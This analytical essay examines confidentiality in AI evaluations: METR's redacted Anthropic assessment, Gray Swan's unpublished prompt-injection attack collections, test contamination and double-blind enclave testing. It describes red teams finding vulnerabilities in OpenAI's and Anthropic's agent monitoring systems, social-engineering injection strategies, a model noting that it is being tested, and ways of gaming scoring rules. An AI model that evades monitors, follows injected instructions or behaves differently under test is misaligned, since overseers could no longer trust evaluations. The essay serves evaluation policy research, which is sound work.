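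METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and it was unusually frank in acknowledging that this affected the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

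Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. It would be a problem if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. The lack of comparisons is a more definite loss, because a government or a large customer would like to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst. METR deliberately made the report less useful for that purpose, though no contract clause required it to. Critics of voluntary testing usually have to infer that evaluators soften their work to protect a relationship, but here an evaluator described some of the ways this happens.

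### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's second assessment covered only Anthropic and went much deeper. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November.

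In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, data on which employees had contributed to progress, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. The agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

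Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's statement, has the fullest account of these terms.

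In the spring, METR could assure readers that nothing important was missing apart from any exceptions it noted, but in November it had to tell them that important information was missing. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR replaced that description with a summary and added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR thought the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

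METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. The estimate is public, but Rodriguez points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. Review by outside experts might have been particularly useful here because METR was so unsure of its finding.

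Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that he shared many of them.

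McCandlish's argument for withholding research methods is reasonable. But withholding them also protects the company's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival. METR judged that for readers in its October 2025 review, when the redactions were small. An independent opinion would be more useful now that they are large. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

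The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR described three recent unreleased Anthropic models, calling them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gave the month each finished training. METR understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator would have needed written permission to publish those details.

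On the same day, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR compared the public report with a private version and other non-public data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the best example in METR's record of an evaluator using confidential access to correct what a developer had told the public. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had an obvious reason not to want the correction. But its redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

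This arrangement gives the evaluator a firmer right to raise an alarm than OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol do, but it doesn't ensure that the evaluator can publish its reasons. That may be enough for readers who already trust METR, but it gives little new evidence to those who doubt its competence or think it is too close to the companies.

### What METR's staff may say

METR also restricts what its own employees say. Its six levels of confidentiality cover relationships with developers, policy work and funding as well as unreleased models. Employees share methods, test tasks and infrastructure more freely within the organisation, and METR eventually publishes much of that work.

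METR employees may not comment on a developer based on non-public information. According to the excerpts METR has published, they may make specific points that public information supports, for instance that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one model scored higher than another in METR's tests. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer has a model anywhere near able to do a certain task, because a confident claim from someone who has seen unreleased models can reveal confidential information.

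A researcher at METR may therefore know that a public debate rests on a mistake and be unable to say so. This may have happened in 2026. As thezvi points out, people who looked only at released models could still argue that AI progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump, while the scores of Anthropic's internal models suggested that it had. METR's team was working with Anthropic's internal data from August, but under this policy the team presumably couldn't use it to correct anyone until the report came out in November.

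The policy also warns employees against confirming that METR doesn't have access to something. If they denied having access to some models and refused to comment on others, people could work out which ones METR was testing. The policy says employees shouldn't forecast on public prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of. So outsiders can learn little from the absence of a METR report on a new model. The developer may have refused access, METR may have been busy, or it may have done work that it can't discuss.

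Secrecy within METR can also make mistakes harder to catch. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can produce or read the model's outputs, and they use a separate, hidden copy of METR's code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR logs slips and near misses. These rules make leaks less likely, but they leave fewer colleagues to check the raw outputs, which matters more when the developer's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the work.

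Developers have reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information in either case.

### Other nonprofits

Apollo Research was still operating under its nonprofit sponsor when it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and it published its report after OpenAI reviewed it. METR published a report covering o1 in January 2025, which METR said didn't need OpenAI's approval. The terms may have differed because of what each nonprofit saw or when it did the work, since METR's report appeared after the model's release.

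In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring, after a member of Anthropic's staff suggested it. METR also announced publicly that Anthropic's system had weaknesses.

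SecureBio's position is different because it is best known for a test, the Virology Capabilities Test. It presumably signed an NDA for the GPT-5 evaluation, as OpenAI's other assessors did. But a virology score reveals little about how a developer built its model, so the developer has less reason to object to publishing the score than to publishing a report like METR's, which draws on internal incidents and private answers. SecureBio has more reason to keep its test questions secret, so that they don't end up in training data.

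## Why commercial firms keep their attack methods private

When a nonprofit evaluator withholds material, it is usually protecting a developer's information or its own test questions. A commercial red-teaming firm also has a stock of attacks to protect. Gray Swan tells customers that it tests AI systems against attacks discovered by more than 23,000 researchers, and that most of those attacks are still unpublished. It uses this as a selling point for both its testing product, Shade, and its defence product, Cygnal. Outsiders can't count the secret attacks or check how many still work, but the claims show that Gray Swan thinks customers will pay for testing and defence based on unpublished attacks.

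### What an attack costs and what it earns

Finding an attack costs money because most attempts fail. In spring 2025 Gray Swan ran a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the costs of staff, computing and judging.

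The average also obscures wide differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later competition, 8.5% of attempts worked on the weakest model and 0.5% on the strongest. If every attempt cost the same, a working attack on the strongest model would have cost 17 times as much as one on the weakest.

A firm can recover the cost of finding an attack by using it many times, because what works on one model often works on others. Andy Zou of Gray Swan said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models (Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*). Publication threatens this income because rivals can copy the attack without paying for the search, and developers can train their models to resist it.

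As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm spends $50,000 finding a new attack, including what it spends on failed searches. Over a year, ten clients would each pay $10,000 more for a test that includes the attack than for one that uses only public attacks.

| When the firm publishes | Clients who have paid extra | Extra income | Income minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | $0 | −$50,000 |
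| After the fourth client | 4 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| After the tenth client | 10 | $100,000 | +$50,000 |

At the start of the year, the unpublished attack is worth $100,000 to the firm. Once the firm publishes it, the attack earns nothing more, because any rival can add it to a cheaper test. Secrecy lets ten clients share the $50,000 cost of the search, which none of them would have paid alone. A firm that expected to publish immediately wouldn't search unless someone else paid.

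The example exaggerates how well secrecy preserves an attack's value. If the first client is a developer that repairs its model, the firm can no longer demonstrate the weakness to companies that build products on that model. Gray Swan sells to both developers and such companies. The firm could still use the attack on other developers' models, but the price it can charge may fall each time a client learns of the weakness.

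The example also exaggerates how much value publication destroys. Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* warns buyers that competing filters rely on attacks "that stopped working months ago". Yet Dziemian and colleagues, most of whose lead researchers work at Gray Swan, found that two of the three most effective strategies in their competition were kinds of social engineering that researchers had discussed well before it. These observations can both be true, because a particular prompt may stop working after a fix while the general idea still works in new words. Secrecy therefore protects the value of exact prompts better than the value of general ideas.

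A rival might also build its own stock of attacks. Throughout the later competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. The best attacks came from very few people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and tasks, and a single person had written all the attacks in each of the four broadest groups. If skilled attackers are scarcer than attacks, Gray Swan's main advantage may be the people it attracts, and it would lose less by publishing old attacks than the invented example suggests.

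### Selling something the buyer can't inspect

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a basic problem with selling information. Buyers can't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. The problem is acute for an attack on an AI system, because a client that reads the attack can immediately start repairing its system.

Red-teaming firms avoid the problem by selling a test instead of individual attacks. The client agrees on a price and signs a confidentiality agreement before the firm reveals which attacks worked. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers an attacker model trained on strategies from its competitions, benchmarks it calls proprietary, and transcripts and raw data they can cite. The client still can't judge the attacks beforehand, so it has to rely on the firm's reputation. Gray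 Swan claims that more developers' publications cite its evaluations than those of any other AI red-teaming company.

Publishing results and hiding attacks both help a commercial firm's sales. A paper with success rates shows buyers that the firm can break leading models, and it doesn't have to include the prompts.

Gray Swan advertises the secrecy more directly to ordinary businesses. Its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* promises tests with attacks that nobody has publicly documented, "giving you a window your competitors don't have", and says that the Arena, the company's competition platform, "isn't a research lab publishing papers". On this account, the customer is partly buying time to repair a weakness that its competitors don't know about.

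The attacks come from contestants. As of June 2025, the Arena's general rules gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share every entry for any purpose. The company can keep using an entry in its products even if the contestant won only a single prize or nothing.

Clients have also helped pay for the search for attacks. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised the prize pool for the 2025 competition to about $170,000. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection says it is sponsoring a three-week bounty on Gray Swan's platform with other leading developers. Any prize money that sponsors provide reduces Gray Swan's need to recover its costs by keeping the resulting attacks secret, but the company still has to pay for the platform and the staff who run it.

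### Which attacks could be trade secrets

American trade-secret law can protect a firm when an employee leaves with its files or a client breaks a promise of secrecy. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the firm must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

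Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is taking apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A firm can therefore sue someone who steals its attacks or breaks a duty of confidence, but not a rival that finds the same attack on its own.

**A collection of prompts** could well qualify as a trade secret, even if some of the prompts are public, because the Act covers compilations. The most valuable part may be the record of which prompts worked on which models, because a rival could reproduce it only by running the tests again. The collection clearly has economic value if customers pay for tests based on it.

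It is harder to say whether Gray Swan has kept its collection of attacks secret. The Arena's general rules forbid contestants to share their attacks only until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes for a challenge, although individual challenges may have stricter rules. After that, a contestant could apparently publish an entry that Gray Swan still uses. The developer of the target model may also see the attack in its logs, and clients receive transcripts. Gray Swan can require clients by contract to keep these confidential, but a developer whose model runs inside a client's product may owe Gray Swan no duty of confidence. A court might decide that the collection as a whole is a trade secret even though many of the prompts in it are not.

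**An automated attack tool** is probably the easiest of these assets to protect. Customers can use Gray Swan's tool, Shade, without seeing its code or the model behind it, and the attacks it produces don't reveal exactly how Gray Swan trained it. The company's standard terms also forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software, which the law might otherwise allow.

Under the same terms, Gray Swan assigns to the customer any rights it has in text that its AI services generate, but it may still use that text to improve those services unless the parties agree otherwise. Read literally, this could mean that the customer owns any attack prompt that Shade generates during the customer's test. The terms date from July 2024, however, and clients may have signed different contracts for red teaming.

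**A general technique** is the weakest candidate for trade secret protection. Once a paper has described it, the firm can't make it secret again. An unpublished technique might qualify for a while, but an expert who sees one successful example may grasp the idea immediately, so the technique could stop being secret soon after the firm starts using it on clients who are free to talk. A patent would protect a technique after disclosure, but patents typically take years to obtain, and by then the models it worked on may be obsolete.

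### Red teaming run through lawyers

Trade-secret law mainly protects the firm's methods. A client worried about what the test will reveal may be able to use attorney-client privilege, which lets it keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a court case if the purpose was to get legal advice.

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain why a company might want to keep its red teaming confidential. Careful red teaming produces many documents. If someone later sues the company, those documents could show that it knew about a flaw and did too little. Fear of creating such evidence could discourage a company from testing properly, or at least from writing down the results.

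When the three lawyers wrote, during the Biden administration, no court had ruled on whether privilege covers AI red teaming. They thought it probably would if lawyers directed the testing to give advice on legal compliance. Most courts look at the main purpose of a communication. A test of whether hiring software discriminates illegally has an obvious legal purpose, but a general test of a model's performance does not, even if a lawyer attends the meetings.

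The lawyers recommend separating testing done for business purposes from testing done for legal advice, following a case about a data breach at the retailer Target. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its outside lawyers, and the court treated the second as privileged. An AI company could do the same with two red teams. Outside counsel should hire the red team for the legal work, preferably from a different supplier, and the contract should state that the team's work will help counsel give legal advice.

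Privilege protects the communications but not the underlying facts, so an opponent in court can still question employees about a flaw, even if they know of it only from a privileged report. The company can also lose the protection by showing the results to outsiders, including regulators, or to employees who don't need them. Disclosing a favourable summary may expose the rest, because courts don't let a company reveal only the part that helps its case.

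Eichen and colleagues say the safest way to preserve privilege is to disclose little or nothing from the red teaming to regulators or the public. A system card has nearly the opposite purpose. A developer that hires Gray Swan for results it can cite has a business purpose and intends to disclose them, so privilege probably wouldn't cover much of that work. Privilege is more likely to cover a second, private test that the public might never hear about. Privilege would also make it harder for the testing firm to reuse its findings, since the client's lawyers would presumably object to sharing the attacks with other customers.

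### What the firms publish

Gray Swan has published more than its advertising to businesses implies. In July 2024 it released nanoGCG, free software that implements an algorithm for generating attacks automatically. Researchers including Gray Swan's founders had published the algorithm in 2023. The company also publishes research on defences and large papers on its competitions.

The paper on the 2025 competition describes common attack strategies, prints shortened examples, and explains how the company selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark. It also announces plans to release the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

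In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues released the software for running their tests but published only 95 of the 2,679 successful attacks in their benchmark. All 95 had worked on the open model Qwen and on none of the closed models in the study. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them, and participating developers received the data on their own models.

Those 95 attacks are probably among the least dangerous in the collection, so publishing them was responsible. They are probably also among the least valuable, because a customer whose product runs on a leading closed model would gain little from a test that used them. A company would have selected much the same attacks whether it was trying to protect the public or its sales, so the selection is no evidence of which motive mattered more.

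Irregular publishes a lot about how it tests models but very little of the tests themselves. By December 2025, its *Publications* page had more than 20 pieces of research, including a taxonomy of cyber abilities, a system for scoring the difficulty of challenges, and evaluations of particular models. One piece proposes reporting the expected cost of each success, because a model that rarely succeeds could still be useful to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. Irregular also published a case study of Spell Bound, a cryptographic challenge it had used to test GPT-5.2. Describing a challenge makes it less useful as a test, but it helps potential clients judge the quality of Irregular's unpublished challenges.

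Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company turns real cyberattacks into multi-stage simulations. Irregular keeps every scenario private to avoid contamination. This differs from Gray Swan's main commercial reason for hiding attacks, though secrecy also makes Irregular's tests harder for a rival to copy.

Irregular's tests sometimes uncover flaws in other people's software, which the company has an established process for reporting. By December 2025 its system had found three previously unknown flaws in two programs, Soft Serve and QuickJS. Irregular disclosed all three, which now have patches. Its 2026 benchmark, *FrontierCyber*, tests models on real phones, databases and networks, and the company reports any new flaws they find to the affected vendors. Irregular's first account of the benchmark described a model that had combined several flaws in a mobile device to reach private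 information, but did not name the device or the model. The company promised a fuller report on its scoring, results and disclosures.

Other commercial work appears in public mainly as a credit in someone else's paper. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), about a system for blocking jailbreaks, thanks Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute for attacking prototypes. The acknowledgement omits what Haize tried and whether it succeeded. Anthropic credits Haize's founder, Leonard Tang, and others with helping to write the paper. Haize also released some software, including Verdict, an open-source library for building AI systems that judge other models' answers. If Haize had a private collection of attacks, it presumably passed to Beacon with the rest of the company in September 2026, so a buyer with no history of publishing safety research may now decide what happens to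 it.

### Whether the secrecy is worth its cost

In the invented example, the best economic argument for secrecy is that without it, the firm would have lost $50,000 on the search, and perhaps nobody would have found the weakness. But if 100 companies run systems with that weakness, only the ten clients learn about it and can protect themselves, while the other 90 remain exposed without knowing it. Publication would warn them, but it would also tell criminals, and some of the 90 would be slow to react.

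How much secrecy helps depends on whether criminals already know the attack. Gray Swan weakens its case for secrecy by warning businesses in its sales material that attackers have already exploited a vulnerability by the time anyone publishes it. If that is usually true, keeping an attack secret protects few people from criminals and mostly prevents non-customers from being warned. But the claim is a sales pitch, and publishing a working prompt would surely help less skilled attackers even if the best ones already had it. The attacks may also not stay secret, since any of the thousands of strangers in the Arena might keep a copy or share one privately.

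The usual compromise in software security is to tell the affected company first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. Gray Swan's *Security* policy asks anyone who finds a flaw in the company's products to allow "reasonable time to respond before public disclosure", and promises not to sue people who report in good faith. If Gray Swan applied the same rule to the attacks it collects, it would tell every affected developer and publish after a reasonable delay.

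That rule would be harder to follow for AI models than for ordinary software. A developer can often fix a software bug completely, but may not be able to fully remove a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that some of the weaknesses they found were common to many models. Publishing the exact prompts on a fixed date could leave systems exposed even if their developers had done their best. This is a good reason to withhold working prompts for longer, but a much weaker reason to withhold a general description or to tell only customers that the weakness exists.

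A firm that sells both tests and filters has a stronger reason to keep an attack secret than a firm that sells only tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 companies each pay an extra $3,000 a year for a filter because it blocks the secret attack. The firm earns another $90,000 a year from the attack, and it loses that income if the developer repairs the model or a rival's filter starts blocking the attack. The firm also has a reason to make a client's risks look serious, since a frightened client may buy the filter.

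Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* presents it as an advantage that the same discoveries train the models inside Shade and Cygnal. The claim has some merit, because people who break AI systems every day should know what a defence has to stop. But a client that buys Cygnal and then tests it with Shade may learn less than it thinks. If the filter was trained on the attacks used in the test, a good result could mean only that it recognises them. The client would learn more by hiring a different firm to attack the filter, or by asking Gray Swan to use attacks kept out of Cygnal's training.

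Outsiders cannot tell whether these incentives have affected Gray Swan's work, but its work with developers and government institutes gives it a reputation to lose. Gray Swan could reduce this doubt without revealing a working attack by publishing how long it typically holds an attack before telling the affected developers, and how Cygnal performs against attacks collected by someone else.

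## When secrecy protects the test or the public

Nonprofits and governments, like commercial firms, keep some test material secret, even when they have nothing to sell. They worry mainly that a developer's model could learn the questions or that a criminal could use the content.

An evaluator worried about contamination has reason to hide its questions from the developer above all. But an evaluator that has got weapons advice out of a model should normally tell the developer quickly, so that the developer can repair the safeguard. A test question needs to stay secret only while evaluators still use it, but instructions for making a pathogen are still dangerous after the test is obsolete.

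### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a model can accidentally absorb published test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ruijie Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. According to MINT Research's research and policy digest, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the abstract of that work mentions "substantial instances" of misuse but gives no fraction, so the figure of half is best treated as Trask and colleagues' reading. *Double Blind Evals* also cites Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found in 2026 that this contamination inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger.

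The direction of the error depends on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test looks more dangerous than it is. If a model has been trained to refuse the exact prompts in a safety test, a developer could release it because it looks safer than it is.

Keeping the questions off the internet doesn't fully protect them. Outsiders usually test a closed model through an API, a connection that carries their prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer could read and store them. Developers can promise to keep no records, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, faced this problem when they tested OpenAI's o3. They used a "semi-private" set, which they acknowledge could leak, and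 kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs.

Bucknall and colleagues also see reasons to hide how a test works. They compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the American emissions test from signs like speed and steering wheel position, and reduced their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is at work and controls the model throughout. It could also exploit a crude scoring rule, for example by making a filter block nearly everything if the evaluator judged the filter only by how many harmful requests it caught.

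Secret questions don't prevent every misleading score. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. MINT Research notes that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos more often mentioned that it was being tested than its predecessors did.

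### What Canada's institute would still publish

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal industry department ISED, has proposed selective disclosure as a way to handle both contamination and dangerous content. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes the approach. Evaluators would publish as much as they safely could, but withhold datasets with dangerous content, details of attacks that could help someone misuse a model, and test questions that models might learn.

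At a minimum, evaluators would state the purpose of the test and the kind of user it represents, since a result for an ordinary user may not apply to someone who rephrases a forbidden question hundreds of times. They would explain the scoring, including the instructions for human graders or the prompt and version of any AI model that did the grading. They would give the version and settings of the model under test and disclose their relationship with its developer.

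Evaluators would also report the uncertainty in their results. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. An evaluator can publish that interval without revealing any questions. If it withholds a dangerous dataset, it can still describe how it built and validated the questions, and perhaps show some artificial examples.

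ISED recommends keeping part of each test private to limit contamination. If a model scores 90% on the public questions but 70% on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. Evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the test, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The right share is still in dispute. The safety test AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* by MLCommons, the consortium that runs the test.

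How much an evaluator reveals would also depend on the audience. Suppose it finds a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The developer would get the details it needs to fix the model. A government institute could also get the method, under suitable controls. The public would get a general account of the test and its result, without details that would let a reader work out the technique.

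That condition could justify withholding a great deal, because almost any detail of a successful attack helps other attackers a little, and the proposal leaves the judgement to the evaluator. It also sets no date for releasing withheld material, for instance after the developer has repaired the flaw. An evaluator that wanted to avoid embarrassing a developer could cite these rules as its reason for withholding details, although it would still have to disclose its relationship with the developer and the limits of the test.

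ISED also differs from Bucknall and colleagues on scoring rules, which it wants evaluators to publish. ISED has the better case for most tests. In the filter example, instead of hiding the rule, the evaluator could remove the loophole by also counting harmless requests blocked by mistake, and then publish the improved rule. Readers also need to know the rule to understand the score.

### Why neither side hands over its secrets

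An evaluator could protect its questions completely by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights. These are among a developer's most valuable assets and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict the mutual privacy problem. It exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each require information that the other wants to hide.

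The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting confidential information. It doesn't need the test questions themselves, but the simplest way to get this assurance is to watch the test, which reveals them. That could be unacceptable to a government, which has reason to hide its questions about cyberattacks or weapons from the developer as well as the public because they may be sensitive for national security.

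When testing is voluntary, evaluators usually concede to developers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that badly designed rules could shift the imbalance in evaluators' favour, for example by forcing developers to give them access that puts the model's security at risk.

Letting the developer watch could improve the tests. After METR's early work on Claude, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, because the tests would be more independent. A neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets could also help, but both sides would have to trust it.

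### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners announced a test that replaces some of that trust with hardware. They call it double-blind because each side hides its property from the other. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the code that runs it. MLCommons supplied prompts on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, taken from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent AI auditing, ran the test and graded the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

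The other partner was OpenMined, a nonprofit whose free software, PySyft, let the two sides submit their files and approve each other's code. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried PySyft in 2024 on the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both of which were public. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial showed which security features were missing. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

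The test ran in an enclave, an isolated environment whose hardware encrypts its working memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read what is inside. The pilot used an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models, on Google's cloud service. Google could send in its model's weights and AVERI could send in its encrypted prompts, and neither could read the other's files.

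Before sending anything, each side uses a process called attestation to check what software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs a report containing these hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each side then compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and sends its files only if they match.

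Ideally, each side can also rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hashes. Without that step, attestation shows that the software matches a known version, but not what that version does.

Trask and colleagues explain the basic idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a simple program, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. The program names the richer one and deletes the data. An AI evaluation is harder because the programs may be secret too. Google doesn't want to show outsiders all the code that runs Gemini, but hidden code could copy AVERI's prompts and send them to Google.

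The proposed solution is to restrict what hidden code can do. A company can black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side can then approve code it can't fully read. PySyft runs the test only after both sides have approved it, and they decide beforehand who receives the results.

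AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and some small-scale figures. OpenMined says Google saw none of the prompts or responses from either test. The partners published their method but no safety score for Gemini. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial AILuminate results, which may be part of the reason. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

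### Where Google still had to be trusted

Enclaves are meant to protect users from a dishonest cloud provider, but this protection depends on the provider not conspiring with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and had the most obvious use for the prompts.

The pilot also skipped some of the checks in its own design. Running Gemini without any of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that every hidden part was restricted to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted less protection than the design calls for against hidden code that could leak its prompts.

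The attestation also had two weaknesses. First, outsiders can't independently reproduce each build of the operating system Google used, because the build process uses private signing keys. They can read the source code, though, and someone outside Google has validated the build process. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI was partly relying on Google to confirm that Google's computer was running the right software.

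Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write without qualification that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report, which all three also signed, supports the weaker claim that stealing the prompts would probably have been difficult and risky for Google, though AVERI couldn't independently rule it out. The pilot still gave AVERI more protection than a promise to keep no records would have.

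Google also had little reason to cheat. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* refers to a preview from June 2025, so the model was about a year old, and it was the cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family. Google's description of it as "frontier class" is generous. Google would have much more reason to want the questions if a test could delay the release of its best model. For such a test, someone other than Google should at least verify the attestation. Another company could also host the enclave, if Google trusted the encryption to protect its weights.

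Larger models would be a technical challenge too. The pilot's model fitted on one chip, but the largest models need many, and the connections between them would need encryption. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia's 2023 tests rather than the pilot. They found that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

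### An earlier prototype and its costs

The pilot's results stayed private, but the same hardware can also prove a public result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this, designed at the University of Cambridge. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions. The developer and auditor then load their encrypted files into an enclave, which runs the test and produces a single overall result. The enclave publishes this result in a permanent log, with a signed statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

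Customers could later use the model in another enclave and receive proof that it was the same model that was tested. This would stop a developer from testing a cautious version and selling a different one. The pilot's technical report describes no comparable check for the public. The proof customers receive shows only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions, and bad questions would make that score a poor measure of the model.

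Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. Their enclave technology couldn't work with a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so they used an ordinary processor and a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. For comparison, they also ran the same compressed model outside the enclave and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

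| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
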